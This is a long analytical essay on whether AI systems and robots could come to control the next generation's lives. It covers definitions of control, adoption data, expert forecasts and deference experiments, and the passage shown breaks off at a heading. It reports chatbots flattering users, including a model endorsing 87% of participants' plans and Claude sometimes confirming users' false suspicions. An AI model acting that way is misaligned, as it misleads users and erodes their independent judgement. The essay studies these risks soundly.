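# Could AI systems and robots come to control the lives of the next generation?

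## The question, the systems and the argument

Artificial intelligence (AI) already affects which videos people watch, what they read about a rash or a fever, and whether a bank lends them money. Some researchers and commentators expect its role to grow until AI systems and robots control how the next generation lives: what they learn, whom they befriend and marry, where they work and how they raise their children. The next generation here means people now under 18 and people not yet born. Control means the power to bring someone's choices to whichever available outcome one's aims favour, and to adjust when that person resists. Steering is weaker, and means shifting people's choices in a consistent direction. A video feed can steer a million teenagers by drawing them slightly towards one kind of clip, without controlling any of them.

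This claim about the future has to be judged almost entirely on measurements of the present. A child born in 2026 will turn nine in 2035 and will probably not settle on a career or a spouse until the 2040s at the earliest. Researchers can observe how people, including some children, respond to today's systems, but applying those findings to a world where such systems are far more common requires a further argument.

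### Four kinds of system

A recommender system is software that ranks posts, videos, products or people by a predicted response, such as a click. Netflix's software, for example, compares a subscriber's viewing record with those of many others, estimates how likely she is to play each title, and puts the likeliest titles first. The effects of such a system therefore depend heavily on which response the company chooses to predict. James Morris, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in an essay for the Pew Research Center, an American survey organisation, that Facebook had set its software to raise engagement and that the software then began to promote false stories, though nobody had programmed it to do so. This is an expert's account, not an experiment, but it shows how a harmless-looking target can have effects that its designers did not choose.

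A chatbot is a program that converses using a language model, which is software trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word. Someone who describes a rash to ChatGPT and asks whether to see a doctor is using a chatbot as an adviser. The model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the conversation so far. Developers also train it on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more useful but also biases it towards answers that people like.

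An AI companion is a chatbot, toy or robot that serves as a friend, partner or confidant, such as a plush bear that chats with a child at bedtime. The bear turns the child's speech into text, passes the text to a language model with instructions to play a friendly character, and reads the reply aloud. Many companions also store notes from earlier conversations and feed them back to the model. A robot adds sensors and motors. Whether a chatbot is an adviser or a companion depends partly on the user. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *2026 U.S. Survey* (2026) describes American adults who confide in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, ask them about important life issues and would be unhappy to lose them.

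An institutional scoring system helps a school, employer, court, lender or public office make decisions about people. Credit scoring is a familiar example. Statistical software identifies which features in past borrowers' records were associated with repayment and uses them to give each new applicant a number. The lender then refuses applicants whose number falls below a cutoff. Half Hour's blog post *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) gives large purchases on credit as a clear example of a decision outside the buyer's control. Because the software is used by the lender, an applicant cannot escape her score by closing an app.

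### How far the systems have spread

The clearest figures for chatbots come from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. At its annual developer conference in September 2026, OpenAI announced that more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week, according to Mesazhi's *Sa njerëz e shfrytëzojnë ChatGPT gjatë javës?*, an Albanian-language news report. The number had grown twelvefold in about three years. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the company's disclosures, which start at 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and pass 400 million in February 2025. These are OpenAI's own counts, and a weekly user may have asked only one question. The company also has a commercial reason to stress them. When the figure was 900 million, OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI* presented it as a sign that AI was "becoming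 part of everyday life for people around the world."

OpenAI's products are spreading, and they now do more than advise. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes personal agents, called dots, that run all the time and act without a prompt. A dot watches a user's email and calendar for changes she may have missed, browses websites on its own remote computer and, with her permission, signs in to her accounts. It can also pay for things, but the user has to confirm every payment. How much she still decides for herself depends on whether she considers each request before confirming it.

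Surveys suggest more modest use than the company totals do. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. About half (49%) used chatbots, and 24% used them daily. One in five had asked a chatbot for medical advice, one in ten for emotional support or advice, and 4% used one for companionship. More people (60%) read the AI summaries at the top of search results than used chatbots, so many now see AI answers without seeking out a chatbot. The survey covered only adults, which limits what it can show about the next generation, and about half of them did not use chatbots, which the claim assumes will be everywhere.

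Household robots are common too, but nearly all of them clean. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts worldwide sales of consumer robots in 2025 at almost 34.2 million. The market research firm IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026) counts 32.72 million cleaning robots shipped that year. The federation's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) reports that 97% of the 20.1 million consumer robots sold in 2024 did domestic tasks, and only 536 were for care at home. About 7,000 full-size humanoid robots were sold in 2025 for commercial and professional work, and many still needed a remote human operator.

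These figures count sales and shipments, not household robots in use, for which there appears to be no reliable worldwide count. They also don't show a trend, because the federation surveys a different sample of suppliers each year. It reports growth of 37% for 2025, while comparing the two years' totals would give 70%. Surveys give some idea of ownership in the United States, where 13% of adults told the Pew Research Center that they had a robot vacuum with AI features. YouGov's *How Americans use and replace their vacuum cleaners* reports that 15% said they owned a robot vacuum of any sort. Robot vacuums have little bearing on choices such as whom to marry, so most of the evidence on how machines influence people's choices concerns software. Robots matter to the claim mainly because the same software may one day run in them.

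### Where the claim comes from

The worry that machines will control people is older than chatbots. In The Conversation's *Rise of the machines*, a scientist predicted that machines "will come to run our lives" and quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who imagined that people would one day be to robots what dogs are to people. The article's evidence was a series of breakdowns: a leap-day fault stopped the payment of medical bills in Australia, the failure of one router board crashed American air traffic control in November 2009, and in August 2003 faulty software let a local outage grow into a power cut for 55 million people. These cases show that people can do little when the computers they depend on stop, but they do not show that computers influence what people want or choose to do.

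For *The Future of Human Agency*, a later and better-documented source, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technologists, business leaders, academics and activists whether, by 2035, designers would build AI-powered machines, bots and systems so that people could "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. Of 540 respondents, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

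This split is a weak forecast. Pew and Elon invited more than 10,000 people, who chose whether to answer, and Pew warns that the results apply only to those who did. The 44% also mixes two attitudes, since Pew describes them as people who "hope or expect" that designers will leave humans in control. Because the question is about design and ease of control, a respondent could answer "no" just because they expected settings menus to stay confusing. The canvassing also closed in August 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so no respondent had seen hundreds of millions of people take advice from a chatbot.

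The written answers are more useful than the percentages. Pew Research Center's *Themes from those who expect tech will not be designed to allow* (2023) sorts the pessimists' reasons into three groups: the companies and governments that run these systems gain little by giving users control, people value convenience and rarely use the controls they do get, and the technology is too complex for most users to direct. Several pessimists did not expect machines to take over. Peter Lunenfeld, who teaches design at UCLA, thought existing power structures would take control of AI from the start. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, likewise wrote in Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life* (2023) that AI systems "will always work for someone" other than the user. On this view, "AI controls her life" may mean "a company uses AI to control her life", and the difference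 matters to anyone who wants to change the situation.

The optimists also had a serious case. Raymond Perrault, who once directed the AI centre at the research institute SRI International, considered the major personal decisions (education, marriage, children, employment and residence) and did not foresee full automation of any of them, though he expected better support for choices in education and work. These are nearly the same decisions that the claim lists. Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future, writing in the same Pew Research Center collection, thought the most common situation in 2035 would be one in which people choose freely among options that a system has already narrowed, and wrongly believe they are in control. He added that the harm could be minor as long as people can still choose something outside those options. Perrault and Cascio could both be right, because a system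 can shape a decision without making it.

Elon University surveyed a new group of experts for *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026), and some 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in shaping people's lives within ten years. Elon News Network's *Elon University report urges institutions to lead response to AI's growing impact* (2026), a student news report on the 386 responses, describes the main danger as a slow loss of control through over-reliance rather than a sudden disaster. The 82% does not represent a rise from the earlier 56%, because a larger role for AI is not the same as less control for people, and an optimist could expect both more AI and more freedom.

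### The argument in seven premises

No single author gives the whole argument. Different people supply different pieces, and a fair reconstruction needs seven premises:

1. People act on AI advice.
2. They lose the ability to decide without it.
3. Systems change what people want.
4. Institutions decide by algorithm, so refusal is costly.
5. The influence begins in childhood.
6. It accumulates across generations.
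7. Nothing corrects it.

A person who acts on a system's advice defers to it. She takes its recommendation in place of her own judgement but could still do otherwise. Dependence, in the second premise, means that she can no longer decide without the system, or can do so only with great difficulty or loss. Deference can exist without dependence, as when a patient follows her doctor's advice for decades and remains quite able to refuse it. The experts who wrote for the Pew Research Center disagreed even about deference. Barrett Caldwell, an industrial engineer at Purdue University, expected companies to offer people control and most people to accept the default settings, much as they accept licence agreements unread. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, observed that people still tend to prefer a human adviser even where the algorithm does better. He suspected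 that software would have to beat humans by a wide margin before people trusted it with important decisions. If he is right, people's willingness to take a system's advice on films is little evidence that they would take its advice on marriage.

The third premise does not depend on people receiving advice. Gary Grossman of the public relations firm Edelman worried, in the Pew Research Center essays, that algorithms that keep showing people what they already prefer make them less open to other views and turn them into people they never meant to become. Such a change would be harder to resist than bad advice, because people whose wishes have changed have no reason to object to getting what they now want. It is also harder to prove, since tastes change for many reasons and every generation acquires some that its parents dislike.

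Scores and automated decisions affect people who have never opened a chatbot. Aram Sinnreich, a communication scholar at American University, told the Pew Research Center that institutions had already handed decisions about loan approvals, bail amounts and health care options to opaque algorithms by 2022, and had no incentive to let people intervene. The fourth premise adds a limit on exit, the ability to refuse or leave a system with bearable consequences. Sam Lehman-Wilzig of Bar-Ilan University told Pew that he expected competing companies to offer personal AI that largely fits each user's values, but public policy to pass to systems that no outsider can direct. In that case, the fourth premise would be true and the third mostly false.

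The fifth and sixth premises extend the argument from individuals to a generation. An adult who starts using a chatbot at forty can compare life with it to the habits and friendships they had before, but a child who starts at four has no earlier life to compare. One of the Pew Research Center respondents, the co-founder of a nonprofit network, wrote that children and young adults "have no idea what they are missing". For the influence to accumulate, that child must also grow up and pass something on, so that her own children begin with less independence than she had. Few of the experts explained how this would happen, and it is the least developed part of the case.

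The argument depends heavily on its seventh premise. Advice, altered wishes and institutional decisions are separate ways of influencing people, so the argument can still hold if one of them fails, but not if people can reliably correct AI's influence. Marc Rotenberg, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the Pew Research Center that governments would pass laws on human oversight and shut down systems that didn't comply. Robert Atkinson, president of a technology policy think tank, expected the market to provide the correction, because people wouldn't use a system that failed to improve their lives. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis opposes both views. It holds that as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, they gradually lose influence over these institutions, and with it the means to correct the process. If Rotenberg or Atkinson is right, AI may greatly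 influence the next generation without controlling it, because people would still be able to limit that influence.

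## What it means to control a life

In *Elbow Room*, his 1984 book on free will, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett considered a common fear that if physical causes settle everything people do, the past controls them as a puppeteer controls a puppet. He replied that the past cannot control anyone because it has no wants. His reply relies on a definition of control from cybernetics, the study of control systems, which Gransier (2015) summarizes in *Daniel Dennett*, a Dutch bachelor's thesis on the book. A controls B if A can bring B into whichever of B's possible states A wants. If A wants B in one of those states but cannot get it there, A lacks control.

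### The conditions for control

On this definition, whoever controls a person needs a range of outcomes to choose from, an aim that picks one of them, and a way to correct her course if she resists. A locked garden gate keeps a toddler off the road, but it cannot send her anywhere else, so it restricts her without controlling her. Correction also requires information. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) describes how dung beetles leave a dung pile in a straight line and return to that line after stones or bushes divert them. They steer by polarised light in the sky, and beetles wearing small shields that block their view of it cannot find their way from the pile. A company that wanted to keep a teenager on a chosen path would likewise need to know when she had left it.

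Someone can cause an outcome without controlling it. Babcock and McShea borrow Dennett's example of a dice thrower, whose hand movements determine how the dice land but who has no control over the result. In a later lecture, *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) makes the same point by comparing remote control with ballistic trajectories. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but cannot redirect it after firing, whereas a drone pilot can keep steering. By the same reasoning, a video that happens to inspire a child to become a vet changes her life without controlling it.

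An AI researcher's draft, *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988), argues that Dennett never made such ideas concrete enough for engineers. It proposes a test that uses automata, simple machines that send one another signals. One automaton can put another into a given state if some sequence of its output signals would do so, even if the signals it will actually send would not. Someone can therefore have power without using it. The test is too broad to define control, however. By this test the dice thrower can roll a double six, because some movement of her hand would produce one, but she does not control the roll because she does not know which movement that is.

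Kearns argues in *Control*, a research poster from Florida State University, that a person controls a state of affairs to the degree that her wanting or intending it causes it, in the normal way, and makes it probable. Someone who wishes for a double six doesn't control the roll, because the probability stays at 1 in 36. Combining this account with Dennett's range gives a fairly exact definition: A controls B's choice among a set of outcomes S, to degree N, if for every outcome in S, A's aiming at it brings it about with a probability of at least N.

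Suppose that 10% of school-leavers choose nursing and 10% choose law, and that a chatbot company can raise either figure to 15% by favouring that career. The company can then steer the group towards whichever of the two careers it wants, but it controls hardly any individual school-leaver, because each still has an 85% chance of choosing something else.

Kearns also distinguishes between how reliably someone controls things, how finely they control them, and how many things they control. Control over a life depends mainly on the number of things controlled. A system might decide almost perfectly what a person watches after dinner and have no control over whom she marries.

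The psychologist B. F. Skinner used a much weaker definition, on which A controls B whenever changes in A reliably produce changes in B. In Gransier's example, rainfall controls the height of a river. A video feed would likewise control teenagers if changing its ranking reliably changed what they watched, so the claim about the next generation would already be true. But the weather and the price of bread would also control their lives in this sense. Gransier objects that Dennett never shows Skinner's definition to be mistaken. A better reason to reject it, Gransier suggests, is that people fear becoming marionettes, and the definition does not distinguish a marionette from a river. Babcock and McShea adopt Skinner's definition, which suits their interest in bacteria and beetles. The claim about AI compares machines with rulers, so assessing it requires Dennett's definition.

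### Manipulation, hypernudges, domination and algocracy

Writers on AI often use "control" interchangeably with other words for power over people that overlap with it, such as "manipulation." Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. *Online Manipulation* (2019), their companion paper, cites journalists' discovery that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure." Manipulation and control can each occur without the other. Such an advertisement is manipulative even if the teenager buys nothing, and control can be entirely open, as in a prison.

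A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defined it, changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. A cafeteria manager nudges customers by putting the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2017) uses the term for nudges that software keeps adjusting to each person. A speed hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, while Google Maps updates its advice using each car's position and live traffic. Yeung, a legal scholar, draws on work that divides any control system into three parts: gathering information, setting a standard and changing behaviour. A hypernudge does all three in a continuous loop and can reach millions of people at once.

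A hypernudge therefore has an aim and a means of correction. It is harder to tell whether it has much range. Yeung considers the technique extraordinarily strong, but her argument is about how such systems work, and how far they can move people is an empirical question.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as exposure to another's unchecked power. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but the master could stop him at any moment and would answer to nobody for it. In Dennett's terms, the master has control but doesn't use it. A person could likewise be subject to the unchecked power of an AI company that had never harmed her.

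The philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean rule by algorithm. The word describes a method of governing but doesn't specify who governs. In *Algorithmic regulation*, Yeung (2018) uses the title's term for something similar, decision systems that manage risk or alter behaviour in some area of life by continually collecting data and computing from it. Danaher compares their concerns in IEET's *Algocracy as Hypernudging* and finds them similar, though he writes about a threat to human agency and she writes about a threat to freedom.

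### Five cases

A driver can ignore any instruction from Google Maps, and the app then works out a new route. The app is not correcting for her resistance to an aim of its own, because the route leads to a destination she entered and can change. She controls where she goes and defers to the app on how to get there. The app's owner could still acquire a little control over the route. Yeung describes how Google's search engine puts paid listings at the top, while searchers rarely look past the first page or two. A navigation company that took money to send drivers past certain shops would have its own aim, which it could pursue as long as drivers tolerated the delay or didn't notice it.

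A strict parent comes much closer to full control. She decides when her son goes to bed, whom he visits and which school he attends. She notices when he disobeys, and she can keep him indoors until he complies. She doesn't need to deceive him, since he knows the rules and who made them. Her control has gaps, because she can send him to piano lessons but can't make him love the piano. It also ends when he grows up, and relatives, teachers and courts can step in if she abuses it. Such control over children is ordinary. Control involving AI would be alarming if whoever held it had no parental duty to the child, or if it never ended.

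A video feed tuned for watch time constantly corrects what it shows. If a teenager skips football clips, the software shows her fewer of them. But it corrects only to keep her watching longer, and its target is the same whether she becomes a nurse or a soldier. The feed may well affect that choice without steering her towards either career. It steers her attention and might, if she is a heavy user, control how she spends her evenings, but it does not control what she does with her life.

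The hardest case is an adviser who is always right and always obeyed. Whether the adviser controls the person's life depends on what she would do if the advice turned bad. If she follows it because it is right, and would notice and stop if it were not, the adviser can lead her only to good outcomes. If she would follow any advice, the adviser has complete control and happens to use it well, and she is in the position of the slave with the kindly master. Her behaviour so far is the same in both cases, so researchers cannot measure control from records of how often people follow good advice, but they can measure it with experiments that give people bad advice.

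When an education authority uses an algorithm to assign pupils to schools, a pupil goes to the school it selects unless her parents win an appeal, move house or pay for a private school. Yeung treats automated decisions as a coercive kind of design, unlike guidance, which leaves the decision to the person. The authority has strong control over this one decision because it can send the pupil to any of several schools and enforce the result without persuading anyone. If the software starts from the families' own rankings of schools, though, the parents supply part of the aim. Control over a single decision is also far less than control over a life, unless universities, employers and lenders go on to treat the placement as a reason for their own decisions.

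### Who would be in control

Whoever could change a system's target and have people's choices follow is in control. For the video feed, this is the company, if it is anyone. TsviBT (2022), in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, describes how X can control Z by controlling how Y controls Z. This control is only as strong as the weaker of its two links, from X to Y and from Y to Z. In an experiment that Yeung discusses, Facebook altered the News Feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether the emotions in posts changed what those users posted. This demonstrated the company's control over the feed, but the feed's control over users is much less certain.

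States can also be at the head of such a line, as the education authority is, often together with companies. According to bidt, a German institute for research on digital change, governments that want to use data to nudge citizens usually need private partners such as telecommunications providers, which moves power further away from individuals. A citizen who wanted to object might struggle to find out whether the government or the company had set the target.

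Dennett's definition seems to rule out control by the system itself, because the controller must want something, and Kearns's does the same by requiring wants or intentions. A commentary from New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) explains why many people would agree: when they speak of a self-driving car's intention to avoid an obstacle, they mean something its designers built in, whereas even the most primitive organism seems to have interests of its own, such as light and food. On this view, a system can only be an instrument of control, so no one is controlled through it unless someone is using it for that purpose.

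Feedback devices are the usual counterexample to the claim that control requires intentions. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, and switches the heating on or off until the two match, whatever the weather. Engineers say that it controls the temperature, though it has no wish for warmth. The automata in the 1988 review have no intentions either, but one can still put another into a chosen state. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* admits that talk of goals in thermostats "makes some people's blood boil" and proposes a stricter test. Explaining behaviour by a goal is justified when it reveals a pattern that a mechanistic explanation would miss. For example, an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers them all.

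By that test a thermostat hardly has a goal, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. A recommender system has a better claim to one. It may show jokes to one viewer and quarrels to another, but in each case it picks what is likely to keep that viewer watching. So a system's lack of intentions doesn't settle whether it is in control. The greater obstacle to saying that it is in control is range. A thermostat pursues whatever setting it has, but the householder chooses the setting and can have the room at any temperature she likes. The same is true of a feed as long as its owner can reset its target. A system would be in control in its own right only if it pursued a target that people could no longer change, and none of the five cases is like that.

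The remaining possibility is that no one is in control. The philosopher Ismael observes that nature is full of systems that seem to be directed from the centre but are not. Companies competing for viewers might form such a system. Each could choose a gentler target than watch time, but perhaps only by losing its viewers to the others. The viewers could still lose control even if no one had control over them. Babcock and McShea describe a swimmer whom a rip current carries out to sea however hard she swims. Nobody controls her in Dennett's sense, but she has lost control of where she is going.

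### Delegation as a form of self-rule

Someone who relies on AI for most decisions may have chosen to do so, and may be freer for it. People have long handed decisions to doctors, accountants and mountain guides, and choosing whom to trust is itself a decision. Good advice also increases control. The dice thrower lacked control because she did not know which movement would produce which result, and people often lack it for the same reason. A school-leaver may be eligible for a scholarship but never apply because nobody has told her about it. If an adviser tells her, an outcome that was only possible becomes one she can bring about because she wants it. By Kearns's measure, she then controls more of her life than before.

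Steady obedience also does not prove that a person has given up her freedom. Gransier reports an argument by Dennett in which a woman refuses a request to torture a stranger, though nobody has threatened her. It would be odd for her to wish that she could just as easily have agreed. She should want the ability to act differently when the relevant facts are different. By that standard, people who defer for decades have lost no freedom, provided that they would stop if the advice began to harm them.

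Biology offers some support for delegation. A bacterium that detects no trace of food moves only according to its internal workings, and it starves. Babcock and McShea conclude that organisms thrive through "partial surrenders" to their surroundings. They count outside guidance as a loss of agency, but one worth accepting. A defender of delegation can go further, using their contrast between the swimmer in the rip current and another who swims out to get away from noisy children. Something external prompts both to move, but the second swimmer goes because she wants quiet. Someone who asks a chatbot how to reach a goal of her own is like the second swimmer.

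Yeung sets a more demanding standard for an autonomous decision. A competent, fully informed person must deliberate rationally and arrive at reasons that they endorse. Few people meet this ideal when they choose a pension or a spouse. If every decision that fell short of it counted as a loss of self-rule, people would already have had little self-rule before AI arrived.

These arguments justify delegation only while the person could still use her own judgement to end it. She is no longer delegating in any useful sense if she would follow any recommendation the adviser made, or if she could not bear the consequences of leaving. A New Hampshire Public Radio commentary gives everyday examples of this dependence. Car mechanics now rely on diagnostic computers, and drivers may forget how to drive. The commentary grants that people's needs would remain their own, but argues that they would still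 have lost some autonomy.

A person also lacks self-rule if her adviser has shaped the wishes she uses to judge it. The writer Sam Harris remarked, "A puppet is free as long as he loves his strings." Dennett agreed, but added that loving one's strings includes guarding them from would-be puppeteers, which requires some privacy of thought. An adviser that stores years of intimate conversations leaves a person less of that privacy than a doctor did. Clicking "agree" when she opens an account does little to protect her, and Yeung argues that notice and consent do not make hypernudges legitimate. A four-year-old whose parents give her a talking bear has not even made the choice to delegate.

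### What the seven premises contribute

Advice (premise 1), altered wishes (premise 3) and institutional decisions (premise 4) can each be enough for control on their own. The education authority, for example, places its pupils without advising them or changing what they want. But a means of control has to work in whichever direction the controller chooses, so premise 1 supports the claim only if people act on bad advice as well as good.

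Control does not require that people lose the ability to decide alone (premise 2), since a parent can control a capable son. But losing that ability weakens resistance and can leave a person unable to stop delegating. An early start (premise 5) and accumulation across generations (premise 6) affect only how much of a life is controlled and for how long. A system that took charge of people at forty and released them at fifty would still have controlled them.

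The absence of correction (premise 7) becomes a harder condition to satisfy as the claim covers more people. One person can be controlled if her own resistance fails, but controlling a generation also requires the resistance of parents, voters, courts and rival companies to fail.

None of the seven premises includes an aim, so all of them could be true even if no company, state or machine could choose how people's lives turned out. The next generation would then have lost control of their lives without anyone else gaining it.

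## Doing what an AI adviser says

Deference, or acting on a system's recommendation instead of one's own judgement, is easy to overestimate. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job, is told she should and resigns may have decided before she asked. To show that she deferred, a researcher has to know what she would have done without the advice.

### Measuring deference

The standard measure, weight of advice, suits experiments in which people make a choice, receive advice and then choose again. It compares how far a person moved with how far she would have had to move to adopt the advice completely:

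Weight of advice = (final choice − initial choice) ÷ (advice − initial choice)

Suppose a woman plans to give £20 to charity, a chatbot recommends £40, and she gives £25. She increased her donation by £5 of the recommended £20 increase, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the chatbot, and a weight of 1 would mean she did exactly as it recommended. If the advice annoyed her and she gave £15, the weight would be −0.25.

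An average can mislead, because 0.25 could mean that everyone moved a quarter of the way or that one person in four moved the whole way. The formula also divides by zero if the chatbot recommends the £20 she already had in mind. Such matches are common because chatbots tend to agree with their users. A high weight isn't a bad sign in itself, because people should follow good advice. It would be evidence of control if the weight stayed high whether the chatbot recommended £40, £4 or nothing at all.

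Much of the research on chatbots uses other measures. Some researchers read records of conversations, some ask people afterwards what they did, and some count how many people change their answer.

### Decisions that users hand to Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort what users believed, judged to be right or did.

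"Reality distortion potential" is the risk that a user forms false beliefs, as when Claude confirms her suspicion that her colleagues are spying on her. "Value judgment distortion potential" arises when she leaves moral questions to Claude, such as whether her partner is a bad person. "Action distortion potential" arises when she lets Claude make or carry out a decision that depends on her values, such as how to word a breakup message.

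A language model rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, the rating was mild if a user asked "should I send this now?" but still made the decision herself, moderate if she regularly handed over significant decisions, and severe if she handed over many decisions in different parts of her life.

Severe ratings were rare. The most common was for reality distortion potential, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings for the other two kinds were rarer still, though each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The rates by subject are much higher, partly because they include moderate ratings and count a conversation if it showed any of the three kinds. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had distortion potential, compared with about 5% for health and wellness, 5% for society and culture, and less than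 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. Users therefore handed over their judgement most often in personal matters, which are the concern of the claim about the next generation.

When users let Claude act for them, they most often had it write complete scripts. Some asked what to say to a person they were dating, and Claude gave them the exact words, emojis and timing, such as waiting three to four hours before replying. A single conversation could run to a hundred exchanges or more. Users appeared to send the messages with little or no change and then come back for the next one. This looks like almost pure deference, but researchers can't calculate a weight of advice for it, because a user who asks for a script has made no initial choice to compare with the advice.

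Sharma and colleagues call all this "potential" because a conversation seldom shows what a user values or does next. They compare it with medicine, where a doctor controls access to drugs and shapes how a patient understands his illness. Every consultation could therefore take power away from the patient, but it does so only if the doctor acts against his interests. Similarly, a shy man who sends a message written by Claude may be saying exactly what he meant but could not put into words.

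The researchers looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as regret or steps a user had taken because of a false belief. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, which would be roughly 720 and 270 of the 1.5 million. They found no actual distortion of value judgements. Some users who had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives came back and wrote "it wasn't me", or that they should have listened to their own intuition.

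The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message have little reason to return and tell the chatbot, and people who have adopted a false belief don't know it is false. Small percentages can also mean many conversations. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. This estimate assumes that other chatbots behave like Claude and attract similar users, which the researchers doubt.

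The study also has a conflict of interest. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which was studying its own product with its own models. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded the conversations that seemed irrelevant, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. Opus came within one level of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rating of "mild" counts as agreeing with "moderate". A model may also be worse at detecting faults that it shares with the model it is rating. However, the team did report an unflattering trend that it could not explain, in which distortion potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had chosen to rate. It also published its prompts, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own chatbots.

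### Whether people follow personal advice, and whether it helps

A conversation record usually ends before the user acts, but *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) includes a follow-up with users. The team, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 British adults in July 2025 and had each of them talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

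Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, since a chatbot also makes suggestions when it talks about something like gardening. People were therefore more willing to follow advice about their problems than about their hobbies. The experiment had no group that received no advice, so it cannot show how many people would have done the same thing anyway. For example, a man who sees a doctor after telling GPT-4o about his back pain might have gone without being advised to.

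The stakes made little difference to whether participants followed the advice. More than 60% said they had followed it even when a language model rated the stakes as high, as did more than 60% of those who described their problem as very severe. Most problems were fairly minor, however. Giving the chatbot personal details about the participant raised the share who followed its advice only from 73.6% to 77.7%. Younger participants were more likely to follow it than older ones, though nobody in the study was under 18.

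The advice did not make participants better off. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported greater gains in well-being than people who did not, but this was just as true in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

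The experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to bad advice, because participants almost never saw any. A second model screened every reply and replaced those it judged harmful, and the researchers later estimated that only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages needed replacing. Other evidence also suggests that everyday advice from chatbots tends to be good. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026), teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice compared replies to people struggling with self-discipline. Without knowing the source, they ranked the replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular replies on the discussion site Reddit. They judged how good the advice seemed, not whether it worked. Still, if chatbots usually give good advice, people may follow it often only because they recognise that it is good.

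### A choice that costs money

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which acting on advice, unlike merely saying one had followed it, could cost participants real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how to split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. If they won, the researchers would carry out the split. One group discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 in a live text chat, another discussed it with a fellow participant, and a third decided without advice. Of the 572 people in the final sample, about 150 served as the human advisers, leaving about 420 who made a decision.

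Participants rated the chatbot 5.6 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.4 for the human advisers, and also found it more rational and more convincing. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the humans, and gave far more facts about the charity.

Yet the donations did not differ significantly. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 after talking to nobody. These results are better evidence that the chatbot and the human had the same effect than that the chatbot had none. The chatbot group gave £4.60 less on average than the group without advice, and the researchers calculated that the results were only about 2.4 times as likely if the chatbot made no difference as if it made one. A larger experiment might find that talking to a chatbot makes people a little less generous.

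The transcripts help explain why participants changed their decisions so little despite trusting the model so much. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the entire £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation it often named no figure, and when it did, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. It also endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. The model had adapted to the people it was supposed to be advising, and by mostly endorsing their plans, it gave them little reason to change.

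Averages could hide individual changes if the chatbot persuaded some people to give more and others to give less. Maier and colleagues do not report a weight of advice that would settle this, though what people planned to give beforehand strongly predicted what they gave. Steering requires a consistent direction, so changes that cancel out would not count as steering even if many people changed their minds. Nobody had told the chatbot to push people in any direction either. Its instructions described the lottery and required it to stay on topic.

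### An adviser that is always wrong

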